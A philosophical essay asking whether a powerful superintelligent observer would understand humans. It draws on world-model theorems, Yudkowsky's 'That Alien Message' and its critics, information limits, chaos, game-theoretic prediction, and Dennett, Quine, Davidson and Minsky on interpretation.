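An agent has to model only what its goals depend on. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is equally capable at everything. They prove that for a broad class of imperfect agents, there is always some sufficiently deep goal at which the agent does almost infinitely worse than the best possible one. A failure rate that holds for all goals of every depth is therefore too much to ask. They replace it with a guarantee for one transition at a time: if the agent passes the either-or tests for the valve, its policy implies an accurate estimate for the valve. Its model of everything else may be completely wrong, and it may succeed anyway because it never relies on the parts that are wrong. (Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only where somebody already knows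 the answer.)

A complete model may even make an agent perform worse. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to carry out a range of aims stated in words must have a partial world model, covering the actions that serve those aims. A robot hand next to a block needs to predict what will happen if it tries to pick the block up, but from across the room it can leave that action out because it would only grab air. In tabletop tasks, robots that considered only useful actions had fewer possibilities to search through and earned higher rewards than robots with full world models. An observer with limited time to plan may likewise have good reason to ignore most of what people are like.

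Even a complete model of this kind could contain no interpretation, just as a cell-by-cell model of the fasting woman would contain none. The theorems assume a given list of states, and the visitor could add the woman's beliefs to that list only by interpreting her first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that a being could predict all our movements and still miss that we have beliefs. Working out the woman's values from her behaviour is a further problem, which these theorems don't address.

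### Destroying and steering

Steller's sea cow was a giant relative of the manatee that grazed on kelp around the Commander Islands in the North Pacific. Georg Steller, the only naturalist known to have studied it alive, came across it in 1741, when his ship was wrecked there. By 1768 hunters had killed the last known one. Steller had described its body and some of its habits, but nobody had found out how long it lived or how many there were.

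The sea cow hunters had a good model of the things they depended on. They knew that the animal was slow and fed near the shore, and that men with a harpoon and a long rope could haul it in. Similarly, Conant and Ashby's hunter has to predict a pheasant's flight for a second or two, but doesn't need to know where it nests. The sea cow hunters probably weren't aiming for extinction. It followed from many separate hunts, none of which depended on how many calves the animals had. The hunters could wipe out a species without understanding it, which counts against the built-in reading, at least for power of this kind.

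Living off the herd while keeping it alive would have been much harder. The hunters would have had to know how many animals they could kill each year, which depended on births, deaths and the supply of kelp, and keep getting it right for decades. Steering of this kind is closer to the deep goals for which the theorems require an accurate model. Destroying a living thing is usually easier, because it survives only within a narrow range of conditions and there are many ways to push it out of that range. An agent with enough force doesn't need to know the precise effect of any of them.

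Extinction also violates an assumption of Richens and colleagues' theorem, that any state can be reached from any other. Living subjects fit that assumption badly even when they survive. After refusing bread 24 times, the woman is not in the state she was in before the first offer, and the visitor can't return her to it without erasing her memory. She will probably react differently to the twenty-fifth offer than she did to the first.

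An observer's power to wipe us out or move the Earth would, by itself, be little evidence that it understood us. We would have much better evidence, at least that it could predict us, if it could choose an outcome in advance and lead particular people to it through many steps as circumstances changed. Even then, we would have to check that it wasn't using force to make prediction unnecessary. A farmer with a good fence can keep sheep in a field for years without knowing where they would go if the fence fell down.

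## Prediction: how far evidence and computation can go

An observer who wants to predict where the sheep would go if the fence fell needs evidence about sheep and enough computing power to work out what that evidence implies. People who expect a superintelligence to predict us easily often assume it would need very little evidence, because it would learn much more from each observation than we do.

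### That Alien Message

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. It takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The pattern of brighter and dimmer stars encodes a binary message, which stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits.

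The bits come in groups of 32, and the message roughly repeats itself every 512 groups, so people take it for a picture with 256 rows. After years of work, two theories survive. Either the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A second picture, which arrives ten years later, fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the automaton's next state. The third picture forces a major revision of the theory, but the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few still images.

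Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and would be treating it as a candidate, though perhaps not yet the leading one. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

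The senders of the message are powerful but slow-witted. They can change the brightness of stars, yet millennia later they are still trying to teach humanity the word "rock", and the humans conclude that the senders have vastly underestimated them. The humans are the weaker side, but they understand the senders better than the senders understand them. A story can't prove anything about real beings, but this one makes it easy to imagine a being with great power and a poor grasp of people, a combination that the built-in reading rules out.

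### Bits about a mind

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but he thinks the limit is very far away. Information theory measures this limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the visitor watching the fasting woman has narrowed her psychology down to 2^40 equally likely candidates, or about 1.1 trillion, which is how many combinations 40 independent yes-or-no traits would produce. The visitor needs at least 40 bits of relevant evidence to tell them all apart.

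Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. If the visitor receives k bits, there are only 2^k different things it might have seen, so it can give at most 2^k different answers. Its chance of naming the right candidate is therefore at most 2^k/2^40. With 30 bits, that is one in 1,024, even if the visitor has infinite computing power.

The visitor learns little from events it already expects. If it is 99 per cent sure that the woman will wait for sunset, seeing whether she does gives it only 0.08 bits on average, so collecting 40 bits would take about 500 evenings. If it had already studied a billion other humans, it would find some of the candidates much more likely than others and would need less evidence from the woman herself.

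Data helps the visitor understand her only if it depends on her psychology. There is usually plenty of data, since one uncompressed photograph can contain tens of millions of bits. But if every candidate mind makes a piece of data equally likely, seeing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. A video of a falling rock might reveal the planet's gravity, the density of its air and, from the camera's three colour channels, something about the camera makers' eyes. This narrows down the makers' psychology a little, but a huge variety of minds could evolve under the same gravity with the same eyes, and studying the video for longer would not tell the visitor that one of the makers was fasting.

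### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method starts with every computer program that might be producing the data. It gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. As new data arrive, it discards the programs that predicted them wrongly. It predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

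The reason this works is easiest to see in the simplest case, where a program produces a string of ones and zeros without any randomness. The total weight starts at no more than 1, because the method counts only programs that are not the beginning of another program. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The true program always remains, with weight 2^−L, so the vote can be wrong at most L times, however long the data continue.

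This predictor could be wrong at most 1,000 times about a creature whose behaviour came from a 1,000-bit program. A program for a particular human, with all her memories, might be trillions of bits long, and a human life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. The limit would then be so high that the predictor could be wrong about her every second of her life without exceeding it. It would almost certainly do far better than the theorem guarantees.

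Turing's result about programs that run forever means that nobody can build this predictor, so a real observer could only approximate it.

### Falling apples

A computational physicist who writes as titotal has argued that the webcam claim is wrong, or at least misleading. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder than that attraction does. In the video they speed up together without moving towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. Someone who had seen only the video could explain it more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

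More video wouldn't help much either, since frame 2,001 adds almost no information to the first 2,000. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from draughts to measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory. At the end, titotal reveals that the apple and grass illustrating the argument are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

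Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he said only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be probable. They also argue that Solomonoff induction favours theories that are short to state, even if they are slow to calculate with, and that Einstein's equations might be about as short as Newton's for a being fluent in the geometry of curved space. That may be true, but "the ground pulls everything down" is shorter than both and fits the same frames.

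The better replies rely on more than the apple's motion. Shadows, drops of water and coloured fringes from the lens all contain information about light, and a theory of light might lead to relativity. But a webcam discards most of that information because it reduces the whole spectrum to three brightness values. The picture's existence is also evidence, even if a computer drew it, because most conceivable laws of physics would never produce anyone who makes pictures. This reply is hard to assess because nobody knows how to calculate which laws would produce such people.

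Titotal seems to be right about the frames themselves. But an observer that only wants to predict the apple doesn't need to choose between the theories, because they all give the same prediction for the next frame. Their predictions differ for an apple on the Moon. Similarly, many theories about the woman fit a week of sunsets and give the same prediction for the eighth, but give different predictions for what she will do when she is ill.

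The laws of physics are also easier to infer than the rules of the woman's fast, because the known fundamental laws can be written in a few lines, while the rules of the fast depend on centuries of historical accidents. Even a superintelligence that could infer general relativity from a blade of grass would have to learn those rules from evidence about people.

### Puzzles with short answers

In 2022 members of LessWrong, a forum that hosts Yudkowsky's story, tried a small version of its puzzle. One of them posted an unexplained binary file under the title *Contest* and gave readers two weeks to find the process that had generated it, which they did in two days. The file contained 2,095 numbers. The program that generated them took two numbers x and y from a queue and put xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the end, halving any numbers that got too big. The winner found the pattern after noticing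 that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones.

In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser counted this as evidence for the power of intelligence but admitted that the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded every step of the program, whereas real measurements usually capture only a small part of a larger system. A follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length, and its author expected nobody to solve it.

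A short program can be hard to find even when there is plenty of evidence. There are 2^512 possible 64-byte programs. If every atom in the observable universe tested a billion programs a second for 100 billion years, they would get through all the 44-byte programs but not all the 45-byte ones. Practical methods have to rely on clues, like the halved numbers in the contest.

Cryptographers design programs that leave no such clues. Suppose the woman decided whether to fast each day by using a cryptographic random-number generator with a secret 256-bit key. A year of her decisions would probably contain enough information to determine the key, but with a good generator the visitor could not feasibly find it, and her choices would look like coin tosses. Ordinary human habits are far easier to spot, but a very small computer would be enough for someone who wanted to be unpredictable.

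### Chaos in the brain

Sometimes no measurement is precise enough to predict what a system will do. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise the measurement can be.

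AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* applies this reasoning to people. It compares them to the weather, where simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on historical records. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. If this chaos amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect people's decisions, no observer could predict those decisions far ahead. Even a copy of the woman's brain would diverge from the original unless the copy was perfect.

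Nobody knows how much of human behaviour chaos makes unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that all our long-term behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false", because we can predict some of it well in advance. The weaker claim that chaos makes some aspects of our behaviour unpredictable seems likely, but those aspects might be trivial. For example, chaos may affect which word the woman says first at dinner but not whether she fasts.

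Critics have mostly disputed the inference from unpredictability to weakness. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would show that humans can't carry out plans, which we do all the time in a chaotic world. A reader's comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that control usually means staying out of situations that only a genius could handle, as when a good pinball player tries to keep the ball away from the disks.

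These are good arguments that chaos wouldn't stop an observer from getting its way, but they don't show that the subject is any more predictable. An observer that avoids chaotic situations is using something like the farmer's fence. A better reply about prediction is that the observer can keep watching. Forecasters take new measurements each day, so they don't need yesterday's forecast to last long. Chaos limits how far ahead an observer can predict, and for human decisions that limit might be a second or a year.

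### Habits and averages

AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact future is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next November, but we can safely predict that London will get more rain that month than the Sahara. Likewise, the visitor can be confident that the woman will eat after sunset on most days of her fast without knowing the minute she will pick up the bread.

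Groups can be even easier to predict. Suppose 10,000 people in her city are fasting and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving up early today. If they decide independently, about 200 will give up, and the total will usually be between 172 and 228. The visitor could get the total nearly right without knowing who will give up. An empire could use that total to decide how much bread to bake, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to set a place for the woman at four o'clock.

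The average is reliable only while people act independently. If a rumour spreads that the authorities have got the date wrong, thousands might stop fasting at once. A person's habits can change too. AI Impacts describes chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and a person's life may be one of them. A chance meeting on a bus might lead to a marriage or a conversion, after which ten years of data about their evenings could be a poor guide to the next one.

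Even an observer that knew everything knowable about her might be able to give only probabilities for what she would do. If all the available facts left a 70 per cent chance that she would refuse the bread, nobody could be right more than 70 per cent of the time over many such cases. A superintelligence might reach that limit when a friend of hers was already right 68 per cent of the time.

### Predicting an equal

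An observer trying to predict another as powerful as itself would have a different problem, even with unlimited evidence and no chaos. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison from what his opponent thinks he thinks.

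In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. Such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing policy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that includes the best policies for players who believe their opponents' policies come from that set. If the set leaves those out, a player who reasons well will do something its equally rational opponent had ruled out.

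*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other (defecting) but both do better if they cooperate. Suppose the only possible policies are to cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then to defect forever. The best response to an opponent with such a policy is also in this set. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting.

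Solomonoff induction has the same limitation. It covers every computable creature, but an agent that used it to choose the best actions would not itself be computable, so a second such agent would have no guarantee of learning to predict the first. Any computable predictor would also fail on a creature that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. But the creature needs enough computing power to run the predictor, so much weaker minds can't avoid prediction this way.

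Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle itself. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle picks between the two answers at random with equal probability. This makes the two outputs equally likely, so neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, there is a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole set. Agents of equal power can then hold consistent beliefs about one another.

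No computer can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one ever more closely, though no one would know when it is close enough. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, point out that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their players all consult the same oracle, but more than one reflective oracle is possible, so two civilisations that had never met might have no reason to share one.

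An agent can fail to learn even when its initial beliefs contain a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it starts out believing that any change would be disastrous, so it never experiments. Agents avoid this trap if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a theory at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Even then, they typically don't learn what would have happened in situations that never came up.

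Equals who understood each other completely might still predict each other's moves poorly. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, so a player who knows the other's strategy perfectly still has only a 50% chance of guessing the next move.

A human facing a vastly stronger observer can't simulate it, so the formal problem of predicting equals mostly disappears. But even without its intelligence, she can play matching pennies against it by tossing her coin instead of choosing a side. The observer will then win only half the time unless it can predict the toss. She can also defy any forecast it tells her, for example by waiting until 4:05 to give in if it says she will do so at 4:00.

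## Interpretation: beliefs, meanings and shared concepts

Even if the visitor overcame these obstacles and predicted every movement the fasting woman made, it might not know that she was fasting. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes Martians in a similar position, an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. They are such good physicists that they can follow Wall Street particle by particle and predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, but they never think of anyone there as believing or wanting anything.

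### Dennett's Martians

Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out what the thing consists of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

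According to Dennett, we should assume that an agent believes the truths that matter to it, if it has had a chance to learn them, and that it wants basic things such as food, comfort and survival. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. By these rules, the visitor should expect the woman to eat, because she is hungry and the bread is in front of her. When she doesn't, it has to look for a special explanation, in this case her fast.

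Dennett's theory is that anything really does have beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in plenty of detail by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and desires. (He excludes a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because we already knew it would stay put.) Nozick's Martians are a problem for this theory because they can predict us without the intentional stance, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. It seems to follow that we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

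Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern in the world. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials, and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that the market would have done the same thing if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if somebody else had placed it.

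He then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the car's whole journey, including the moment when it brakes to avoid a collision five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

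As Dennett admits, a Martian who competes against an Earthling is already treating him as someone with beliefs. An audience member in Oxford also objected that if the Martian included the Earthling's body in its calculations, it would have predicted the Earthling's prediction too, and nothing would surprise it. Dennett answered that the Martian would still be baffled, because it would have calculated the Earthling's words without being able to see how someone who knew nothing about the traffic could get the answer right.

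### What a perfect predictor lacks

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, argue that the contest proves less than it seems to. Suppose the Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing that a rock could get stuck on, and predicts that a rolling rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, one collision at a time, would find this prediction just as magical, even though rocks have no beliefs. In this case, the Martian lacks a way of reasoning from where something will end up to where it will be on the way.

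The stockbroker is a better example because it doesn't depend on the Martian's surprise. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. We can describe it by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. The picture has a pattern if we could also reproduce it from a shorter description, such as "blocks of ten black dots and ten white dots, with the following exceptions". The shorter description exists whether or not anyone has thought of it, so a pattern can be real even if some observers can't see it.

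His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, though it might need about ten trillion of them. An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. Another observer who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict White's next move by working out the best one. The second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but would do vastly less work.

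If the first observer only wants to predict the grid and has unlimited computing power, it has everything it needs. The Martians could even discover Dennett's pattern by brute force, simulating the stockbroker with different finger movements and finding that the effect on the market is always the same. But the list of movements would be endless, and the short way to say what they have in common is that they are all ways of ordering the shares.

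Not knowing about beliefs would handicap the Martians more if they wanted to change what people do. We could make the broker cancel his order by telling him that General Motors is about to go bankrupt, and it wouldn't matter much whether we phoned or wrote. The Martians would have to search through possible arrangements of particles for one that led to a cancellation. They also couldn't ask him anything, since asking a question means treating the other person as someone who might know the answer.

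Dennett seems to be right that the Martians miss something, though his opponents are right that a perfect predictor might never be worse off for it. But chaos and quantum mechanics rule out perfect prediction for real observers, and calculating a city's future particle by particle would waste an enormous amount of computation even if it were possible. A real observer would therefore have a strong reason to look for the shortcut of predicting people from their beliefs and desires.

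McGregor and Chrisley argue that it would find one, even if it began with only physical concepts. They imagine a scientist who has never heard of beliefs or goals and is studying a small blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials the blob ends up under the right chute, and it never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist can therefore work out roughly where the blob must be after three seconds using where it started and where it will finish. This is already something like explaining the blob's movement by its goal. Now suppose something diverts the ball without affecting the blob. The scientist should expect the blob to go to the chute where the ball would otherwise have come out. To predict this, she has to refer to a state of affairs that isn't real, which functions like a false belief.

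This is a thought experiment, and a blob that chases a ball is much simpler than a woman who believes that God has asked her to fast. It makes it plausible that an observer who studied us would arrive at something like the idea of belief, but it gives no reason to think that the observer would then get our beliefs right.

Researchers who study neural networks are in a position rather like the Martians'. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that they can compute exactly what a network will do with any input but don't understand how it does most of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the research can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn, and it is a conjecture that they can.

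### Translating from nothing

A visitor looking for the woman's beliefs would probably start with what she says. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how far a linguist could get with an unknown language and no dictionary or interpreter. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same", and different translations of that word would fit different translations of "gavagai".

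Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that this problem never goes away. We learn language entirely from what we observe other people say and do, so there is nothing more to meaning than that. Two translation manuals could therefore fit everything the speakers would ever say or do and still conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that, for Quine, nothing in the world makes one of the manuals right, which is a stronger claim than that we can't find out which one is.

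Many of the visitor's problems would be more ordinary. If the woman says a certain word every evening just before she eats, it might mean "sunset" or "now I may eat". The visitor can find out which by waiting for a day when she has eaten early. If she still says the word at dusk, "sunset" is the better translation. Quine's claim concerns only the rival translations that would remain after every possible test of this kind.

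Those rival manuals give little reason to doubt that a powerful observer could understand the woman. Quine thought that even the whole truth about physics wouldn't settle which translation is right, so a perfect brain scanner wouldn't settle it either. But if no manual is uniquely right, an observer that can't choose between them isn't missing any fact. And if Quine was wrong because something in her brain does settle what she means, the observer can look for it there.

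An interpretation may also have few serious rivals. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense.

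The philosopher Donald Davidson was more interested in how an interpreter could get started. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter initially knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that most of what the speaker accepts as true is true. If the woman says a certain sentence only when it is raining, the visitor should translate it as "it's raining". It could instead translate the sentence as "it's dry" and conclude that she is always wrong, but then it would never learn anything from what she said.

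Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

A visitor can interpret the woman charitably without sharing her religion. The visitor can begin with her sentences about bread, rain and neighbours, and use them to work out what she says about God. Dennett similarly guesses that more than 90 per cent of anyone's beliefs are ordinary truths about their surroundings. Religious and scientific beliefs are a small minority, though they get most of the attention.

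The visitor has to judge what is true and reasonable by its own standards, which could mislead it. If it thinks that no sensible creature goes hungry beside food, it might charitably conclude that she believes the bread is poisoned. It would discover its mistake when she ate the bread at sunset. A less obvious mistake could last for years. If the visitor saw no reason to believe in God, it might decide that she fasts for her health, because that would make her seem more sensible. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a better rule, which is to attribute the beliefs that it would make sense for someone in the speaker's position to have, even if they are false. But to apply this rule, the visitor must already know a good deal about how humans form beliefs.

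Two charitable interpreters might also interpret the same person differently. Davidson thought this was harmless, like measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett disagrees. He imagines two observers who each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behavior well and treat their failed predictions as noise. They sometimes make opposite predictions about important matters, and neither is right often or regularly enough to show the other how to improve. Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. If he is right, a very capable observer could have an excellent interpretation of someone and still be badly wrong about her at a moment that matters.

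### Minsky's case for shared concepts

Charity works only if interpreter and speaker share enough concepts to agree about ordinary things. Minsky argued that humans could talk to intelligent aliens that wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways, although he called his arguments "very weak".

His first argument, which he called economics, is that every intelligence has to manage with limited time, space and materials. To do this well, it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. Suppose a creature had no idea of an object and took in each scene as a whole. Fifty features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so the creature would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects lets it recognise a few things that stay the same while everything else changes. A creature that solves hard problems also has to break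 them into easier ones, which requires some idea of a goal.

The other argument, sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives, so anyone who searches through ideas from the simplest up will find the same few. Minsky based this on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to run all possible Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A machine that did something close to counting would have to be far more complicated, so a mind would probably find ordinary counting many times before it found the alternative.

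Minsky also considers what happens if we change arithmetic slightly. If we leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to be something else, perhaps 5. That makes 5 an even number, and the changes spread until we have merely given the old numbers new names. If we make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 has to equal zero and 4 + 5 has to equal 3, and the numbers become useless for keeping track of sheep. He concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or hopelessly complicated, and that this is why people can understand each other perfectly about numbers.

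Sparseness would also help with Quine's problem. If two meanings fit everything a speaker says, one is probably much more complicated than the other, so the speaker and listener will both have chosen the simpler one. Quine could reply that this explains why translators agree but doesn't show that there is a fact about which translation is right. Agreement might be enough for an observer that wants to continue the conversation.

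The experiment is good evidence about very simple machines, but a religious fast is not a simple idea. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warns that the ideas we find easy aren't necessarily simple. Standing on two feet feels easy because our brains have elaborate machinery for it, and religion and family may feel obvious for similar reasons. The visitor could therefore share the woman's ideas of number, object and goal, and see that she is giving up bread for some goal, without knowing what that goal is.

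When an imaginary critic asks about aliens that have evolved far beyond us, Minsky makes his most important concession, that communication with them may not be feasible. His arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and gaining more control over the physical world. Beyond that, we and the aliens might share little more than ways of keeping track of space and time.

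If that is right, more power could mean less common ground, contrary to what people usually assume. Understanding would still be possible. Minsky was considering whether the two sides could converse, which requires each to understand the other. The visitor only has to understand the woman. It might have kept records from when it still needed food, or be able to reconstruct what such a life is like. But this would take work, and its own current concerns would be a poor guide.

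### Untranslatable languages

Davidson argued that two groups' concepts could not differ completely. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if neither can translate the other's language, and that it is hard to make sense of a total failure of translation. Any evidence that we can't interpret some creatures' noises at all is also a reason to doubt that the noises are speech. To recognise them as speech, we would have to credit the creatures with fairly complicated beliefs and intentions, and we could hardly do that without understanding some of what they say.

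Davidson questions whether many small differences could add up to a total one. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated *them* correctly.

Davidson thinks that partial failures of translation don't reveal different schemes either. If we apply the principle of charity and the woman still says something odd about the sun, we can conclude that she has a different concept of the sun or that she has unusual beliefs about it. He sees no clear way to tell which.

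Philosophers have objected that Davidson's argument confuses what exists with what we could recognise. Thomas Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp some of the concepts adults use. A philosopher among them who argued that no such concepts existed would be wrong. We may be in the same position relative to some higher being. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, argues that Davidson's own work illustrates a way to keep the distinction between conceptual schemes and their content.

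Nagel's example doesn't raise the same doubt about whether the observer can understand others, because the adults in it have no trouble with a nine-year-old's concepts. But those adults were once human nine-year-olds themselves, so a visitor who never was might not understand the concepts as easily.

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it helps only an observer that has already recognised us as speakers. His view is consistent with a visitor hearing human speech, failing to interpret it, and concluding that it is just a noise humans make. The argument also doesn't imply that translation is quick, since a language could be translatable in principle and still take centuries to learn.

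### Lions, alien science and alien grammar

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known remark on the other side, that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He thought words get their meaning from the activities they are part of, and a lion's life has little in common with ours. Taken literally, the remark is doubtful. We share hunger, pain and fear with lions, and if one said "I'm hungry" while looking at a zebra, most people would feel they had understood it.

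Just before his remark about the lion, though, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with completely strange traditions but still can't make sense of its people. This is a more realistic danger for the visitor. It could translate "I am fasting" correctly, and know that fasting means choosing not to eat, and still not see why anybody would take pride in it. A being that lives on starlight has never gone without a meal for someone else's sake, or sat down to one with its family. It could learn these facts about us, as we have learned how plants live on light, but it would have to learn them one at a time, while another human could guess most of them.

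In the same 1985 book as Minsky's essay, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a related argument that a science depends partly on the senses, needs and interests of those who produce it. He was answering the common argument that aliens must have the same science as us because they live in the same universe. Creatures in an ocean might have a superb theory of how water flows but, if they never encountered a magnet or a thunderstorm, no theory of electromagnetism. Their science and ours could both be correct and still overlap very little.

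Rescher's argument is strongest against people who plan to use physics to start a conversation. It is weaker when applied to a civilisation that can cross interstellar space, which has probably had to deal with electromagnetism. But even if its physics were identical to ours, that would not help it much in understanding fasting.

Noam Chomsky has argued that humans are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that every human language follows and that lets children learn to speak so quickly. In a 1983 interview, he said that if a Martian spoke a language that broke these principles, we couldn't learn it the way we learn English or Swahili. We would have to study it slowly, over generations, as scientists study physics. A visitor without our universal grammar would presumably have to study English the same way, though it might be much better at investigating things than we are. Chomsky's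 argument is therefore a reason to doubt that understanding would be effortless, but not that it is possible.

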